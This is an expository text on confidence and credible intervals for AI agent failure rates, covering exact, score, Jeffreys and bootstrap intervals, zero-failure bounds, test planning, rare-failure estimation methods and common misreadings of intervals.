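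The Jeffreys interval is a credible interval. The analyst starts with a probability distribution over the possible failure rates (the prior), updates it on the observed count, and reports a range that holds 95% of the resulting probability. The Jeffreys prior amounts to adding half a failure and half a pass to the data, so the limits are the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of Beta(k + ½, n − k + ½). These parameters lie halfway between those that give the exact interval's lower and upper limits. For 2 failures in 50, the interval is 0.8% to 12.2%. Analysts can judge it by its coverage whatever they think of priors, and people who don't otherwise use Bayesian methods often recommend it on that basis.

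When the true failure rate is 2%, the mid-P, Blaker and Jeffreys intervals all contain it after 0, 1, 2 or 3 failures, as the exact interval does, so all four have 98% coverage. At other rates, the coverage of these three intervals differs from that of the exact interval.

### Guaranteed or average coverage

Statisticians have argued for decades over whether the guarantee is worth its extra width or coverage of about 95% on average is enough, though nobody in the dispute defends the normal bar. In a 1998 paper, Alan Agresti and Brent Coull argued that approximate intervals are better than "exact" ones. They proposed a simple repair of the normal bar, adding two failures and two passes to the data and then calculating as usual. A slightly more careful version adds 1.92 of each and gives 0.3% to 14.2% for the flight agent. Brown and colleagues recommended the score or Jeffreys interval for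 small samples and the Agresti–Coull interval for larger ones. Lu puts the change at about 40 trials, above which the score, Jeffreys and Agresti–Coull intervals are much alike. Below about 20 to 40 trials, Lu recommends exact or Bayesian intervals.

The case for average coverage is that the guarantee costs width, and width costs trials. Thulin works out how much. The expected width of the 95% exact interval is approximately

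2 × 1.96 × √(θ(1 − θ)/n) + 1/n

plus smaller terms. The square-root part is the width that the normal bar would have if it used the true rate, and 1/n is extra. Suppose a laboratory expects a failure rate of about 5% and wants an interval 5 points wide in total. It needs 329 trials for the exact interval. Without the 1/n term the formula gives about 292, so that term accounts for nearly 40 trials, or an eighth more testing. If each trial is an hour of an agent's work and a specialist has to check the result, that is real money.

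The case for the guarantee is that a tester has one agent with one failure rate, and the coverage she gets is the coverage at that rate. Better coverage for other agents doesn't help her. Averages over rates also need weights, and the usual choice weights every rate from 0% to 100% equally, so only a twentieth of the weight falls on failure rates below 5%. An evaluator of a fairly reliable system works almost entirely in that range, where the score interval's coverage can be 91% or 84%, as the table above shows.

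The choice between the score and exact intervals matters more at the lower limit than at the upper. With 2 failures, the upper limits are 13.5% for the score interval and 13.7% for the exact interval, and with no failures they agree to within a tenth of a percentage point. Someone who wants to know how bad the agent could be therefore loses almost no precision by insisting on the exact interval's guarantee. The lower limits for 2 failures differ more, at 1.1% and 0.5%, and the score interval's errors also occur at this end. The exact interval is therefore most useful to a tester who wants to show that an agent fails *more* often than some threshold, for instance to block a release.

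### Simulations designed for AI evaluations

All of these arguments are older than language models. Two recent studies ran the comparison again with AI evaluations in mind.

Bowyer and colleagues began with the simplest case, one model and independent questions. They drew 100 true success rates at random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. For each rate they generated 200 artificial data sets of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and for each data set they calculated intervals at 100 confidence levels from 80% to 99.5%.

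With 100 questions, the 95% normal bar had coverage of 92.5%, averaged over all success rates, most of which are not close to 0 or 1. Coverage is lower when failures are rare. With 100 trials, the binomial formula gives coverage of about 87% at a failure rate of 2%, and 63% at 1%.

The study also tested the bootstrap, a popular general-purpose method. The analyst draws a new sample of the same size from the original results, with replacement, and records its failure rate. She repeats this thousands of times (10,000 in this study) and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the rates. For 2 failures in 50, that gives 0% to 10%. After a run with no failures, every resample has a failure rate of zero, so the interval has zero width, as the normal bar does. Coverage was again well below the stated level in small samples. Both methods also gave wider intervals than their actual coverage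 required.

The score interval came close to its stated coverage at all four sizes, and so did a credible interval based on a uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally probable before the data come in. The exact interval's coverage stayed above its stated level, but the authors judge that interval too wide for practice and recommend either the score interval or the credible interval.

The same faults appeared in real results. On a 20-question LangChain test in which models have to spell out words by calling 26 single-letter tools, some of the normal bars extended past 0% or 100% and others had no width. Both faults also appeared on 15 problems from the AIME mathematics competition. The paper's title advises against the normal bar for fewer than "a few hundred" data points, but the authors deliberately don't name a sample size at which it becomes safe. There may be no such size, given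 what can happen between 145 and 150 trials, and there is no need to find one because the alternatives are as easy to compute and no worse in large samples.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) uses a harder set of rates. The paper is mainly about errors by model judges, but its appendix compares intervals for a single pass rate when the verdicts are correct. It uses 12 fixed pass rates from 2% to 98%, seven of which are within 10 percentage points of 0% or 100%. Arawjo simulated 2,000 evaluations for every combination of pass rate and sample size, with samples of up to 100, and reported the result for the worst combination as well as the mean.

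In a further test, Arawjo used real benchmark results from 15 model-benchmark pairs in a public collection called OpenEval, and ran six more models on nine benchmarks. Arawjo treated the pass rate on a full benchmark as the true pass rate, and small random samples from that benchmark as the evaluations. The last column below gives the mean for the pass-or-fail benchmarks.

| Procedure | Mean coverage | Worst coverage | Mean width, in points | Mean coverage, real results |
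|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal error bar | 82.6% | 16.6% | 18.2 | 90.6% |
| Bootstrap | 82.5% | 16.6% | 18.3 | 91.0% |
| Score interval | 95.3% | 90.8% | 20.9 | 95.8% |
| Jeffreys interval | 95.6% | 89.0% | 20.2 | 95.6% |
| Uniform-prior credible interval | 94.9% | 81.0% | 20.9 | 95.9% |
| Exact interval | 97.6% | 95.0% | 23.0 | 97.5% |

The 16.6% is expected, because at a rate of 2%, ten trials contain no failure 82% of the time, and each of those evaluations gives a bar of zero width. More elaborate versions of the bootstrap did no better in the worst case. Replacing 1.96 with the larger multiplier from Student's t-distribution, a standard small-sample correction, raised mean coverage only to 83.7%.

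The normal error bar did better on real results, where its coverage rose from 85% with 15 items to 95% with 100. Someone whose models pass between 20% and 80% of a benchmark could use it for years without noticing a problem, which may be why it is still in use. For failure rates of a few percent, the results for artificial rates near 0% or 100% are a better guide than the real results.

Arawjo also combines width and misses in the interval score, which is the width of the interval plus, when the interval misses the true value, 40 times the distance by which it misses. (The 40 is 2 divided by the 5% error allowance.) Lower is better. On the artificial data, Jeffreys scored 0.239, the score interval 0.244, the exact interval 0.248 and the normal bar 0.441. The exact interval was about 10% wider than the score interval but made up for most of that by missing less often and by smaller distances.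 On this evidence, the argument between exact and approximate intervals is over a difference of a few percent, which is far smaller than the gap between either and the normal bar. Arawjo's software, evalstats, uses the score interval by default. Jeffreys did about as well, but Arawjo preferred a frequentist method for consistency with the rest of the package.

Even the "worst coverage" column makes the approximate intervals look somewhat better than they are, because the simulation includes no true rates below 2% or above 98%. With 10 trials, the score interval's coverage falls to about 84% at a true rate just under 1.8%, which is just outside the simulated range. With 50 trials, the dip occurs at about 0.35%. The exact interval has no such dip because its coverage guarantee holds at every true rate.

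### Whether the Bayesian interval had an advantage

The uniform-prior interval did very well in the experiment by Bowyer and colleagues but had a worst case of 81% in Arawjo's. The first experiment drew its true rates from the same uniform distribution that the interval assumes, which guarantees 95% coverage on average. For any count, the updated distribution puts 95% of its probability inside the interval. If the true rates come from the prior, 95% of the true rates behind that count therefore lie inside the interval. Averaging over the counts still gives 95%, whether there are 3 questions or 3,000. Such a simulation can expose a bug in the code, but it can't show that the interval would work for a particular agent.

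The score interval uses no prior, so its good result in the same experiment is a real finding, but that result describes only an average over all failure rates.

The authors tested the effect of a mismatched prior in an appendix. They kept the uniform prior for the calculation but drew the true success rates from three other distributions, centred on 50%, about 83% and about 17%. They also fixed the rate at 50%, 80% and 95% and simulated 3,000 data sets for each. The mismatch made the Bayesian intervals too wide, but the effect faded fairly quickly as the number of questions grew.

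That is reassuring for the rates tested. However, the fixed success rate closest to 0% or 100% was 95%, a failure rate of 5%, and the distribution centred on 83% success rarely produces rates that extreme. There is also reason to expect the opposite result closer to 0% or 100%. Coverage averaged over all rates is exactly 95%, so if it is above 95% for rates in the middle, it must be below 95% elsewhere.

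The binomial formula shows where the uniform-prior interval's coverage drops. With 50 trials, the interval has the same coverage as the score interval at all six rates in the earlier table, including 84% at a failure rate of 0.35%. Its coverage falls to 79% as the rate rises towards 0.48%, because below that point a single failure puts the whole interval above the true rate. The low point of 81% in Arawjo's simulation fits the same pattern. With 10 trials, the interval after one failure starts at 2.3%, so for an agent that fails 2% of the time, the interval contains the true rate only when all 10 trials pass, which happens 82% of the time.

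A 95% credible interval that leaves out 2.5% of the probability at each end always starts above 0%, even when no trial fails. With 50 trials, its lower limit is at least 0.05%, so its coverage is zero for any failure rate below that. For example, it never contains the true rate of an agent that fails once in 3,000 trials. An easy fix is to set the lower limit to zero whenever there are no failures, but the short program that Bowyer and colleagues print for readers to copy doesn't include it.

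These misses all make the agent look worse than it is, which does no harm to a cautious upper limit but would harm a developer whose agent really does fail once in 300 bookings. If that agent were evaluated on 50 trials, about one evaluation in seven would include at least one failure, and both the score interval and the uniform-prior interval would then exclude the true rate. The exact interval would still contain it if there were only one failure.

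## When no failures, or very few, are seen

A reliable system usually gets through a small evaluation without a failure. An observed rate of 0% with a zero-width error bar doesn't show how high the true failure rate could be. For that, the tester needs the upper bound, which can be calculated by hand when there are no failures.

### The zero-failure bound and the rule of three

If the failure rate is θ, each trial passes with probability 1 − θ, and n independent trials all pass with probability (1 − θ)ⁿ. For a one-sided 95% bound, the tester rejects every candidate rate that gives a clean run a probability of 5% or less. The boundary U is the rate at which (1 − U)ⁿ = 0.05, so

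U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 100 trials without a failure, U is 2.95%. For a two-sided 95% interval, 0.025 replaces 0.05 and the upper limit rises to 3.62%.

The rule of three approximates the one-sided bound U as 3/n. Taking logarithms of (1 − U)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − U) = ln 0.05, which is −2.996, and ln(1 − U) is close to −U when U is small. The approximation is always slightly too high, which is the safe direction. After 10 trials without a failure it gives 30%, where the exact bound is 25.9%, and after 100 it gives 3%.

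Other confidence levels need other numerators, such as 4.6 for a one-sided 99% bound. So do other counts. With many trials, the 95% bound is about 4.7/n after one failure, 6.3/n after two and 7.8/n after three. A single failure thus raises the bound by more than half. (In all of these, n counts independent draws from the population of tasks, so 100 runs of one easy booking don't qualify.)

### Planning a test around the bound

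Suppose a buyer will accept the flight agent only if testing shows, with 95% confidence, that it fails less than 1% of the time. An agent with a failure rate of exactly 1% passes n trials in a row with probability 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 299. So the tester needs 299 trials without a failure. She needs 2,995 to show a rate below 0.1%, and about 300,000 to show a rate below 1 in 100,000. If each booking took a minute and she ran them one after another, that last test would take almost seven months.

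The 299-trial test protects the buyer, because an agent that fails 1% of the time or more has at most a 5% chance of passing. But it also often rejects a developer's agent that meets the requirement. An agent that fails 0.5% of the time has half the failure rate the buyer allows, yet it passes only about 22% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, an agent would need a failure rate of about 1 in 5,800, which is about 1/58 of the buyer's limit.

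The tester can reduce this risk by allowing some failures, but she then needs more trials to keep the buyer's protection the same:

| Failures allowed | Trials | Chance of passing at a 0.5% rate | Chance of passing at a 0.1% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |
| 3 | 773 | 46% | 99% |
| 17 | about 2,550 | 90% | over 99.9% |

A developer who believes the agent fails about once in 1,000 bookings would probably choose 473 trials with one failure allowed. If the true rate is nearer 0.5%, only a much larger test gives the agent a fair chance of passing. Either way, the tester has to settle the plan before starting. If she begins with the 299-trial test, sees a failure and then extends it to 473, the agent has had two chances to pass, and the 5% error rate no longer holds.

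Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives a formula for the number of trials that limits both kinds of wrong decision. His main example is obstacle detection for driverless trains. Write θ₀ for the highest acceptable failure rate and θ₁ for the rate of a good system that ought to pass. Then

n ≥ (a√(θ₁(1 − θ₁)) + b√(θ₀(1 − θ₀)))² / (θ₀ − θ₁)²

where a is 1.28 if the good system may fail the test 10% of the time, and b is 1.645 if a system right at the limit may pass 5% of the time. With θ₀ at 1% and θ₁ at 0.5%, this comes to about 2,580 trials, close to the last row of the table. The gap between the two rates is squared in the denominator, so a system that is only slightly better than required is very expensive to approve. For a true rate of 0.8%, the formula gives about 19,000 trials.

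Wiesbrock also gives a simpler formula for the number of trials needed to estimate the failure rate to within a margin d. For 95% confidence, it requires (1.96/d)² × p̂ trials, where p̂ is the observed failure rate. After a run with no failures, p̂ is zero, so the formula requires zero trials, for the same reason that the error bar has zero width. A tester who expects few failures should use the exact bound instead.

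The limit may also have to hold for each group of cases separately. In another of Wiesbrock's examples, the requirement is to miss a person on the tracks at most once in 100 million cases. The system misses people with light skin once in 10 billion cases and people with dark skin twice in 100 million. If the two groups are equally common, the average is about 1 in 100 million, so the system nominally meets the requirement. A buyer who wants the limit to hold for both groups needs about 300 million trials without a failure for each group.

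### Absolute and relative precision

An acceptance test only has to show that the failure rate is below a limit. Measuring the rate takes far more trials, and the tester first has to decide what counts as precise. A margin of plus or minus 4 percentage points is reasonable for a rate of 40% but useless for a rate of 0.1%, since it can't distinguish one failure in 1,000 from one in 25.

McGrath and Burke (2024), in *Binomial Confidence Intervals for Rare Events*, show what goes wrong if a tester plans with a fixed margin of error. For an expected rate of 0.1% and a margin of 4 percentage points, the usual sample-size formula, based on the normal error bar, gives 3 trials. With so few trials, the 95% error bar would contain the true rate only 0.3% of the time. For a rate of 10% and a margin of 0.04 percentage points, the same formula gives 2.2 million trials, far more than most people would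 need to learn that a rate is about 10%.

One recommendation is to state the margin of error as a fraction of the failure rate. For n trials and a failure rate θ, the standard error divided by the rate is √((1 − θ)/(nθ)). When θ is small, this is close to 1/√(nθ), so relative precision depends almost entirely on nθ, the expected number of failures. At 95% confidence, a margin of half the rate takes about 15 expected failures, and a margin of a tenth takes about 384. For an agent that fails once in 10,000 bookings, those margins require about 150,000 and 3.8 million trials, respectively.

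McGrath and Burke suggest a relative margin between 0.1 and 0.5 and try it on real data. In 2021, commercial jets had 23 accidents in 21.6 million departures. The 95% normal bar runs from 0.66 to 1.54 per million, a relative margin of about 0.4, which they consider acceptable. In a trial of a COVID-19 vaccine, 8 of 21,720 vaccinated people caught the disease. The relative margin was 0.69, and if the true rate equalled the observed one, the normal bar would cover it only 89% of the time.

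They find that the normal bar, the score interval and the exact interval perform much alike once the relative margin is at most 0.5. This weakens the case against the normal bar, because the sample sizes at which it does worst are too small to measure a rare failure rate by any method. The case still holds for most AI evaluations, where few testers can wait for 15 failures. The comparison also treats coverage above 96% as a fault, which counts against the exact interval, although a cautious tester may accept the extra coverage.

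A run with no failures has no relative margin, because the observed rate is zero. McGrath and Burke consider limits of about 3.6% after 100 trials without a failure far too wide for finding the order of magnitude of a small rate, but adequate for checking whether the rate is below 10%.

### Limits that a regulator fixes in advance

So far the buyer has simply chosen the 1% limit. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) argue that AI regulation mostly lacks such figures. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust without saying what failure rate is acceptable. Levy and Perl propose that a public authority first set an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs it applies to. A developer would then have to show that an upper bound on the system's failure rate is no higher than that figure. They base this on aviation, where a critical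 function such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion hours.

Setting the figure first is a clear advantage of the proposal, though the statistical part is weaker. How much risk people should accept is a value judgement, and a developer who has already seen the test results is badly placed to make it.

Levy and Perl estimate the probability of failure from a model's confidence scores instead of counting failures. The tool they use, RoMA, takes one input, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and makes many slightly altered copies. For each copy, it records the model's highest confidence in any wrong answer. It then fits a normal curve to these scores and uses it to calculate the probability that a wrong answer would score highest. An extension, gRoMA, averages the result over randomly chosen inputs and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average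 of numbers between 0 and 1 is likely to be from its true value.

RoMA can report a failure probability of one in a million after testing a thousand altered copies without a failure, because it extends a fitted curve far beyond the observed scores. The figure is wrong if the curve is wrong in that range. Levy and Perl say that the formal guarantee lapses when the scores fail a test of normality, which often happens when they simulate typing errors in text for language models. They point out that RoMA was still accurate in one such case, estimating robustness at 94.44% when the true value was 94.61%. But that error of 0.17 percentage points is more than a million times as large as a failure-rate limit of one in a billion.

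The sample sizes are a further obstacle. Levy and Perl mention that a developer can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate in advance how many samples a limit of one in a billion requires at 99% confidence. Even if every sampled input had an estimated failure probability of zero, the developer would need about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ inputs. The exact bound for pass-or-fail trials with no failures would require 4.6 billion, which is also out of reach for most systems. For the buyer's 1% limit at 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 15,000 trials and the exact bound requires 299.

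Even a valid certificate would cover less than its name suggests. gRoMA starts from inputs the model already classifies correctly, so it measures how often a disturbance turns a right answer into a wrong one. A braking system that misses 1% of pedestrians in clear photographs could still do well. The certificate also excludes deliberate attacks and any input outside the agreed range. Levy and Perl illustrate the procedure with an automatic braking system and leave certifying a real one to future work.

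Ordinary counting can work for a less strict limit on the failure rate. In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) consider a component that recognises stop signs. The tester must show with 99.99% confidence that it misses at most 0.2% of them. With 100,000 test images, the component passes if it misses fewer than 149. The smallest possible test uses about 4,600 images and allows no misses. A component that misses 0.12% of signs would almost never pass that test, but it would pass the 100,000-image test more than 99% of the time.

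Kläs and colleagues also estimate how often the component will meet inputs outside the tested range, such as signs seen after the car has crossed a border. Nobody can test these inputs representatively, so the researchers assume that the component fails on all of them. If such inputs make up 0.05% of its use, those failures take up a quarter of the 0.2% allowance. The test must then show a failure rate below 0.15%, which allows only a little over 100 misses in the same 100,000 images. The 0.05% comes partly from experts' judgement, so the final claim is no longer purely statistical, but the reader can see what it assumes.

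### Steering the test towards likely failures

Most random trials of a reliable system are passes, which give the tester little information. Importance sampling runs more trials where failures are likely and then corrects the estimate for this oversampling.

Suppose 1% of the flight agent's bookings are multi-city trips, on which it fails more often. A random sample of 1,000 bookings would include only about 10 of them, so the tester instead draws 500 multi-city trips and 500 ordinary ones. The tester then weights each result by the booking's probability in normal use divided by its probability in the test. The weight is 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, for a multi-city trip and 0.99/0.5, or 1.98, for an ordinary one. If the agent fails on 100 multi-city trips and no ordinary ones, the estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.02 / 1,000, or 0.2%. The weights make the estimate unbiased as long as every booking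 on which the agent could fail has some chance of entering the test.

A tester may not know in advance which tasks are hard. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, used the failures they observed to decide where to look. They took nine templates for school arithmetic problems, with slots for names, objects and numbers, and generated about 100,000 versions of each. They had three small models answer each version several times, and counted a trial as a failure if the majority answer was wrong.

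Failures clustered in certain versions of a template. On one template, which asks how many of a juggler's balls are a certain colour, 82% of the failures by OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b came from versions that used the fraction 2/7. The cross-entropy method finds such clusters, starting with all values for a slot equally likely. The tester draws a batch, looks at which values appear in the failures, and makes those values somewhat more likely in the next batch. Kim and colleagues did this ten times, then mixed in between 10% and 50% of the original distribution. Without this step, a failure on a version that the test hardly ever draws would get an enormous weight.

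In the best case, this reached the same interval width as random sampling with 1/156 as many trials, for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a template about harvesting fruit, where it failed 0.095% of the time. No other combination of model and template gave more than about a 17-fold reduction, and Gemini had almost no reduction on a template about popcorn. The 156-fold reduction also depended on taking the majority of 16 answers. With 8 answers, the reduction on the same template was about threefold, and with 4 it was negligible. A majority vote removes random errors and leaves the systematic ones, which are the ones that cluster, so an agent that makes each booking only once would probably benefit less.

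"Five nines" means a success rate of 99.999%, or one failure in 100,000. The lowest failure rate that Kim and colleagues managed to estimate was about 17 times higher. Some models had no failures at all on some templates, and the method then had nothing to steer by. For these the authors used the exact interval, which runs from 0 to 5.3 per million after a million clean samples. This is the zero-failure formula again, at the two-sided 99% level. (They drew the samples from a stored pool of answers, so strictly the limit applies to that pool.)

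### Why weighted results need a different interval

With unweighted trials, a candidate failure rate determines the probability of every possible failure count, so the tester can work out that rate's acceptance region. With weighted trials, she also needs to know how often the agent fails on each kind of booking. A failure rate of 0.2% could mean that the flight agent fails on a fifth of multi-city trips and nothing else, or that it fails on 1 in 500 bookings of either kind. In the 1,000-trial test above, the agent would fail about 100 times in the first case and about twice in the second.

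Kim and colleagues therefore use a normal approximation, in which a 99% interval is the weighted estimate plus or minus 2.58 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from the variation among the weighted results. The 95% version for the flight agent runs from 0.16% to 0.24%, which is too narrow. Seeing no failures in 500 ordinary trips is consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.6% on such trips, and ordinary trips make up 99% of all bookings, so the overall rate could be about 0.8%. The interval excludes that rate because the ordinary trips showed no variation and added almost nothing to the standard error. If one of them had failed, the estimate would have doubled to 0.4% and the interval would have been about ten times as wide.

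The tester could get a guarantee by calculating an exact 97.5% upper bound for each kind of trip and averaging the two, weighted by how common each kind is. This gives a 95% upper bound of 0.97%. If she had drawn 1,000 bookings at random and seen 2 failures, her bound would have been 0.63%. Steering made her estimate much more precise but her guarantee worse, because it left fewer trials for the ordinary bookings she needed to show were safe.

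Kim and colleagues checked for poor coverage by repeating each test 100 times. They counted a saving only if at least 98 of the intervals contained the true rate, which they could calculate very accurately from the stored answers. The check is useful but coarse, since a procedure with real coverage of 96% would pass it about 23% of the time.

### Amplifying failures in a fine-tuned model

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, keep the task fixed and change the model. Their method is for developers who have fine-tuned a model to make some failure rare and still have the earlier version. In their main example, they fine-tuned the open-weight model Qwen3-8B to write code that compares secret tokens safely. The model fails if it writes a plain equality test, whose running time can leak information about the secret.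 Each version typically has no failures in 2,000 runs, so the rule of three gives both the same upper bound of 0.15%, and the developer can't tell whether the training helped.

The first step is to make the failure common. At every point in a text, each version of the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). ALE reverses the change that the training made to these probabilities and then exaggerates it:

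log p(token) = log p(token, earlier model) + α × [log p(token, earlier model) − log p(token, fine-tuned model)]

with a rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α to −1 gives the fine-tuned model, 0 gives the earlier model, and larger values move further away from what the training taught. At α = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 runs failed.

The amount of amplification, α, must be large enough to produce failures to learn from, but not so large that almost every run fails and the failure rate stops responding to α. To choose α, ALE runs the model 128 times at each of a series of values and measures how far the outputs have drifted from the earlier model's. It uses this drift to calculate a rough stand-in for the failure rate, then picks the highest α at which the logarithm of that stand-in is still rising in a straight line. Nobody has to judge these runs as pass or fail, which saves money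 when judging is expensive.

What remains is to get from the amplified failure rate back to the real one. The failure rate is the total probability of all the texts that count as failures. For each failed text in the sample, the two models' token probabilities show by what percentage its probability would change if α changed slightly. The average of these percentages over the sampled failures estimates the slope s of the log failure rate. ALE then follows a straight line down to the model of interest:

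estimated rate at β = observed rate at α × exp((β − α) × s)

where β is −1 for the fine-tuned model and 0 for the earlier one. Suppose the slope were 1.5. Going from 4.5 to −1 would multiply the observed 12.1% by exp(−8.25), for an estimate of about 3 in 100,000. With a slope of 1.6 it would be less than 2 in 100,000, so small errors in the slope matter a good deal. The estimate also assumes that the line stays straight over a stretch where the tester has seen no failures.

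The same 1,024 runs also give a second estimate, by importance sampling. Each failed text is weighted by its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the amplified one. This method doesn't assume a straight line, but it requires the amplified model to produce the same kinds of failure as the real model.

Reichherzer and colleagues compared ALE with direct counts for 41 failure rates, some as low as a few in 100,000. The straight-line estimate was within a factor of three of the direct count for 37 of them. That is an impressive saving, since counting such rare failures directly can take hundreds of thousands of runs. The comparison necessarily leaves out failures too rare to count, which are the ones for which a developer would most want the method. Results for complete functions, which can fail in several ways, were more mixed than for short expressions. Four of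 the twelve function results show the range:

| Failure rate from direct counting | Straight-line estimate, as a multiple of it | Importance-sampling estimate, as a multiple of it | Share of the counted failures that also appeared in the amplified runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012% | 1.31 | 0.013 | 0% |
| 0.008% | 0.12 | 0.041 | 12% |
| 0.39% | 5.03 | 1.32 | 90% |
| 0.81% | 1.52 | 1.05 | 100% |

In the first row, none of the programs that made up the real model's failures appeared among the amplified ones. The importance-sampling estimate was about 77 times too low, and even the top of its 95% interval was less than a fiftieth of the direct count. Reichherzer and colleagues calculated these intervals with the bootstrap, which can't account for kinds of failure that are missing from the observed runs. A developer couldn't have noticed the problem from the amplified runs alone, because the last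 column requires the direct count that ALE is meant to replace. A large disagreement between the two estimates is a warning sign, but in the second row both were far too low.

A developer could use ALE to judge whether a rate is nearer 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, or to compare two versions of a model. It is much less suitable for an acceptance test, where an estimate eight times too low could let a model pass when it should have failed. It also needs the full token probabilities of both versions, which outside evaluators of a commercial model rarely have. In these experiments, each rate is for a single fixed prompt, so a very low rate on one programming task doesn't imply a low rate on another.

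## What the interval says, and whether to report a single figure as well

If the flight agent passes 10 trials out of 10, the exact 95% interval for its failure rate runs from 0% to 30.8%. A rate of 20% is well inside the interval because an agent that fails on one booking in five still passes all 10 trials 10.7% of the time, which isn't rare enough for the test to reject that rate. The result fits a failure rate of 1% much better, since an agent with that rate passes all 10 trials 90% of the time. The interval includes 20% because 10 trials are too few to exclude it, not because the result is evidence that the agent fails that often.

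The common mistake of treating a value as established because a test did not reject it is called the "fallacy of acceptance". Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, take the term from Mayo and Spanos, who write on the foundations of testing.

The probability that an agent's failure rate is 20% depends on information that the interval doesn't use. Suppose 90% of a supplier's agents fail 1% of the time and the other 10% fail 20% of the time. If one of these agents passes all 10 trials, the chance that it is one of the bad ones is 1.3%. If the shares were reversed, the chance would be 52%. The interval is 0% to 30.8% in both cases.

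The 95% is the procedure's coverage, not the probability that this particular interval is right. A procedure can have 95% coverage without using any information about the agent. Imagine a tester who rolls a 20-sided die and reports "0% to 100%" unless she rolls a 20, when she reports an empty range. Her procedure has exactly 95% coverage, but as soon as she sees the die she knows whether her interval is right. (Morey and colleagues use a 50% version of this example.) Real procedures are better than this, but the probability that held before the data came in may not hold afterwards.

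Neyman, who applied coverage only to the long run, accepted this. Morey and colleagues quote him as writing that a statistician who states that the interval contains the true value is deciding to behave as if it did, and that this decision doesn't involve belief.

### How well each rate fits the result

Some rates inside the interval fit the observed count much better than others, as the table below shows for the earlier example of 2 failures in 50. The p-value here is twice the smaller of the two tail probabilities, capped at 100%, so it equals 5% at both ends of the exact interval. The likelihood of a rate is the probability of exactly 2 failures at that rate, and the table gives it as a fraction of the likelihood at 4%.

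| Candidate rate | p-value | Likelihood relative to 4% | Bits of information against the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 3.5% | 0.06 | 4.9 |
| 1% | 18% | 0.27 | 2.5 |
| 2% | 53% | 0.67 | 0.9 |
| 4% | 100% | 1 | 0 |
| 6% | 83% | 0.82 | 0.3 |
| 8% | 45% | 0.52 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 22% | 0.28 | 2.2 |
| 13% | 6.8% | 0.09 | 3.9 |
| 14% | 4.4% | 0.06 | 4.5 |
| 20% | 0.3% | 0.004 | 8.6 |

As the assumed failure rate rises, both the p-value and the likelihood climb steeply from near zero and then fall more gradually. The likelihood has a single peak at 4%, while the p-value has a flat top from about 3.3% to 5.3%. The observed count is about 14 times less probable at the upper limit of 13.7% than at 4%, so the rates in the interval are far from equally good guesses.

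The evidence against a failure rate also changes gradually across the ends of the interval. For this reason, Rafi and Greenland (2020), in *Semantic and cognitive tools to aid statistical science*, recommend the S-value, which is shown in the last column. It is −log₂ of the p-value, and it gives the number of heads in a row from a fair coin that would be equally surprising. The usual 5% cutoff is 4.3 bits, so the results may be hardly more surprising under a rejected rate than four heads in a row. The interval includes 13% and excludes 14%, but their S-values differ by less than one bit, or one toss.

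Rafi and Greenland propose calling the range a "compatibility interval", because it contains the values most compatible with the data, given all the other assumptions behind the calculation. Their example of what can otherwise go wrong is a 2017 study of antidepressants in pregnancy, led by H. K. Brown. Autism diagnoses were 61% more frequent among exposed children, and the 95% interval ran from 0.3% less frequent to 159% more frequent. Because the interval just included "no difference", Brown's team reported no association. But the p-value was 5% for no difference and 37% for a doubling, so a doubling fitted the data much better. A developer would make the same mistake by reporting that 2 failures in 50 are "consistent with our 1% target" without adding that they are more consistent with 8%.

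Compatibility is a weak claim. Rafi and Greenland note that complete fabrication of the data is always compatible with the data. Likewise, a clean run is compatible with a judge that passes everything. Rafi and Greenland reject the name "uncertainty interval" because the range leaves out uncertainty about the assumptions, and Greenland (2019) also argued against that name in a published debate. Mansournia, Nazemipour and Etminan (2022), in *P-value, compatibility, and S-value*, call "confidence" and "significance" overconfidence terms. "Acceptance interval" is open to a similar complaint, since it can suggest that someone has accepted the rates inside. Changing the name may not help much, because Rafi and Greenland say there is little evidence that any proposed reform, including theirs, improves reporting unless journal editors enforce it.

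### Experiments on how people read intervals

In *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues surveyed 120 researchers and 442 students in psychology. They gave respondents a 95% confidence interval for a mean, from 0.1 to 0.4, and asked them to mark six statements about it true or false. One statement was that the true mean has a 95% probability of being in that range. Another was that the true mean has at least a 95% probability of being greater than 0. None of the six statements follows from the interval.

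About 2% of respondents marked all six statements as false, according to *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 55 such studies. Experience made practically no difference. The researchers endorsed more than three of the six on average, according to a later summary by Hoekstra, Morey and Wagenmakers (2018). When another team put similar statements to 1,479 scientists in China, over 90% endorsed at least one that was false.

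Miller and Ulrich suggested that respondents may have understood the survey's statements differently from how they were intended. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015) reply to them in *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals*. García-Pérez and a co-author objected that every statement in the survey was false, and added two that they considered true. One was that the data are compatible with a mean between 0.1 and 0.4. The other was that this range has a 0.95 probability of containing the true mean, which Lytsy and colleagues regard as the mistake at issue. In another study in the review, on medical residents, the answer marked as most correct was that there is a "95% likelihood" that the true value is in the interval. So some of the people who test for this misreading share it, or at least reject the rule that makes it a misreading.

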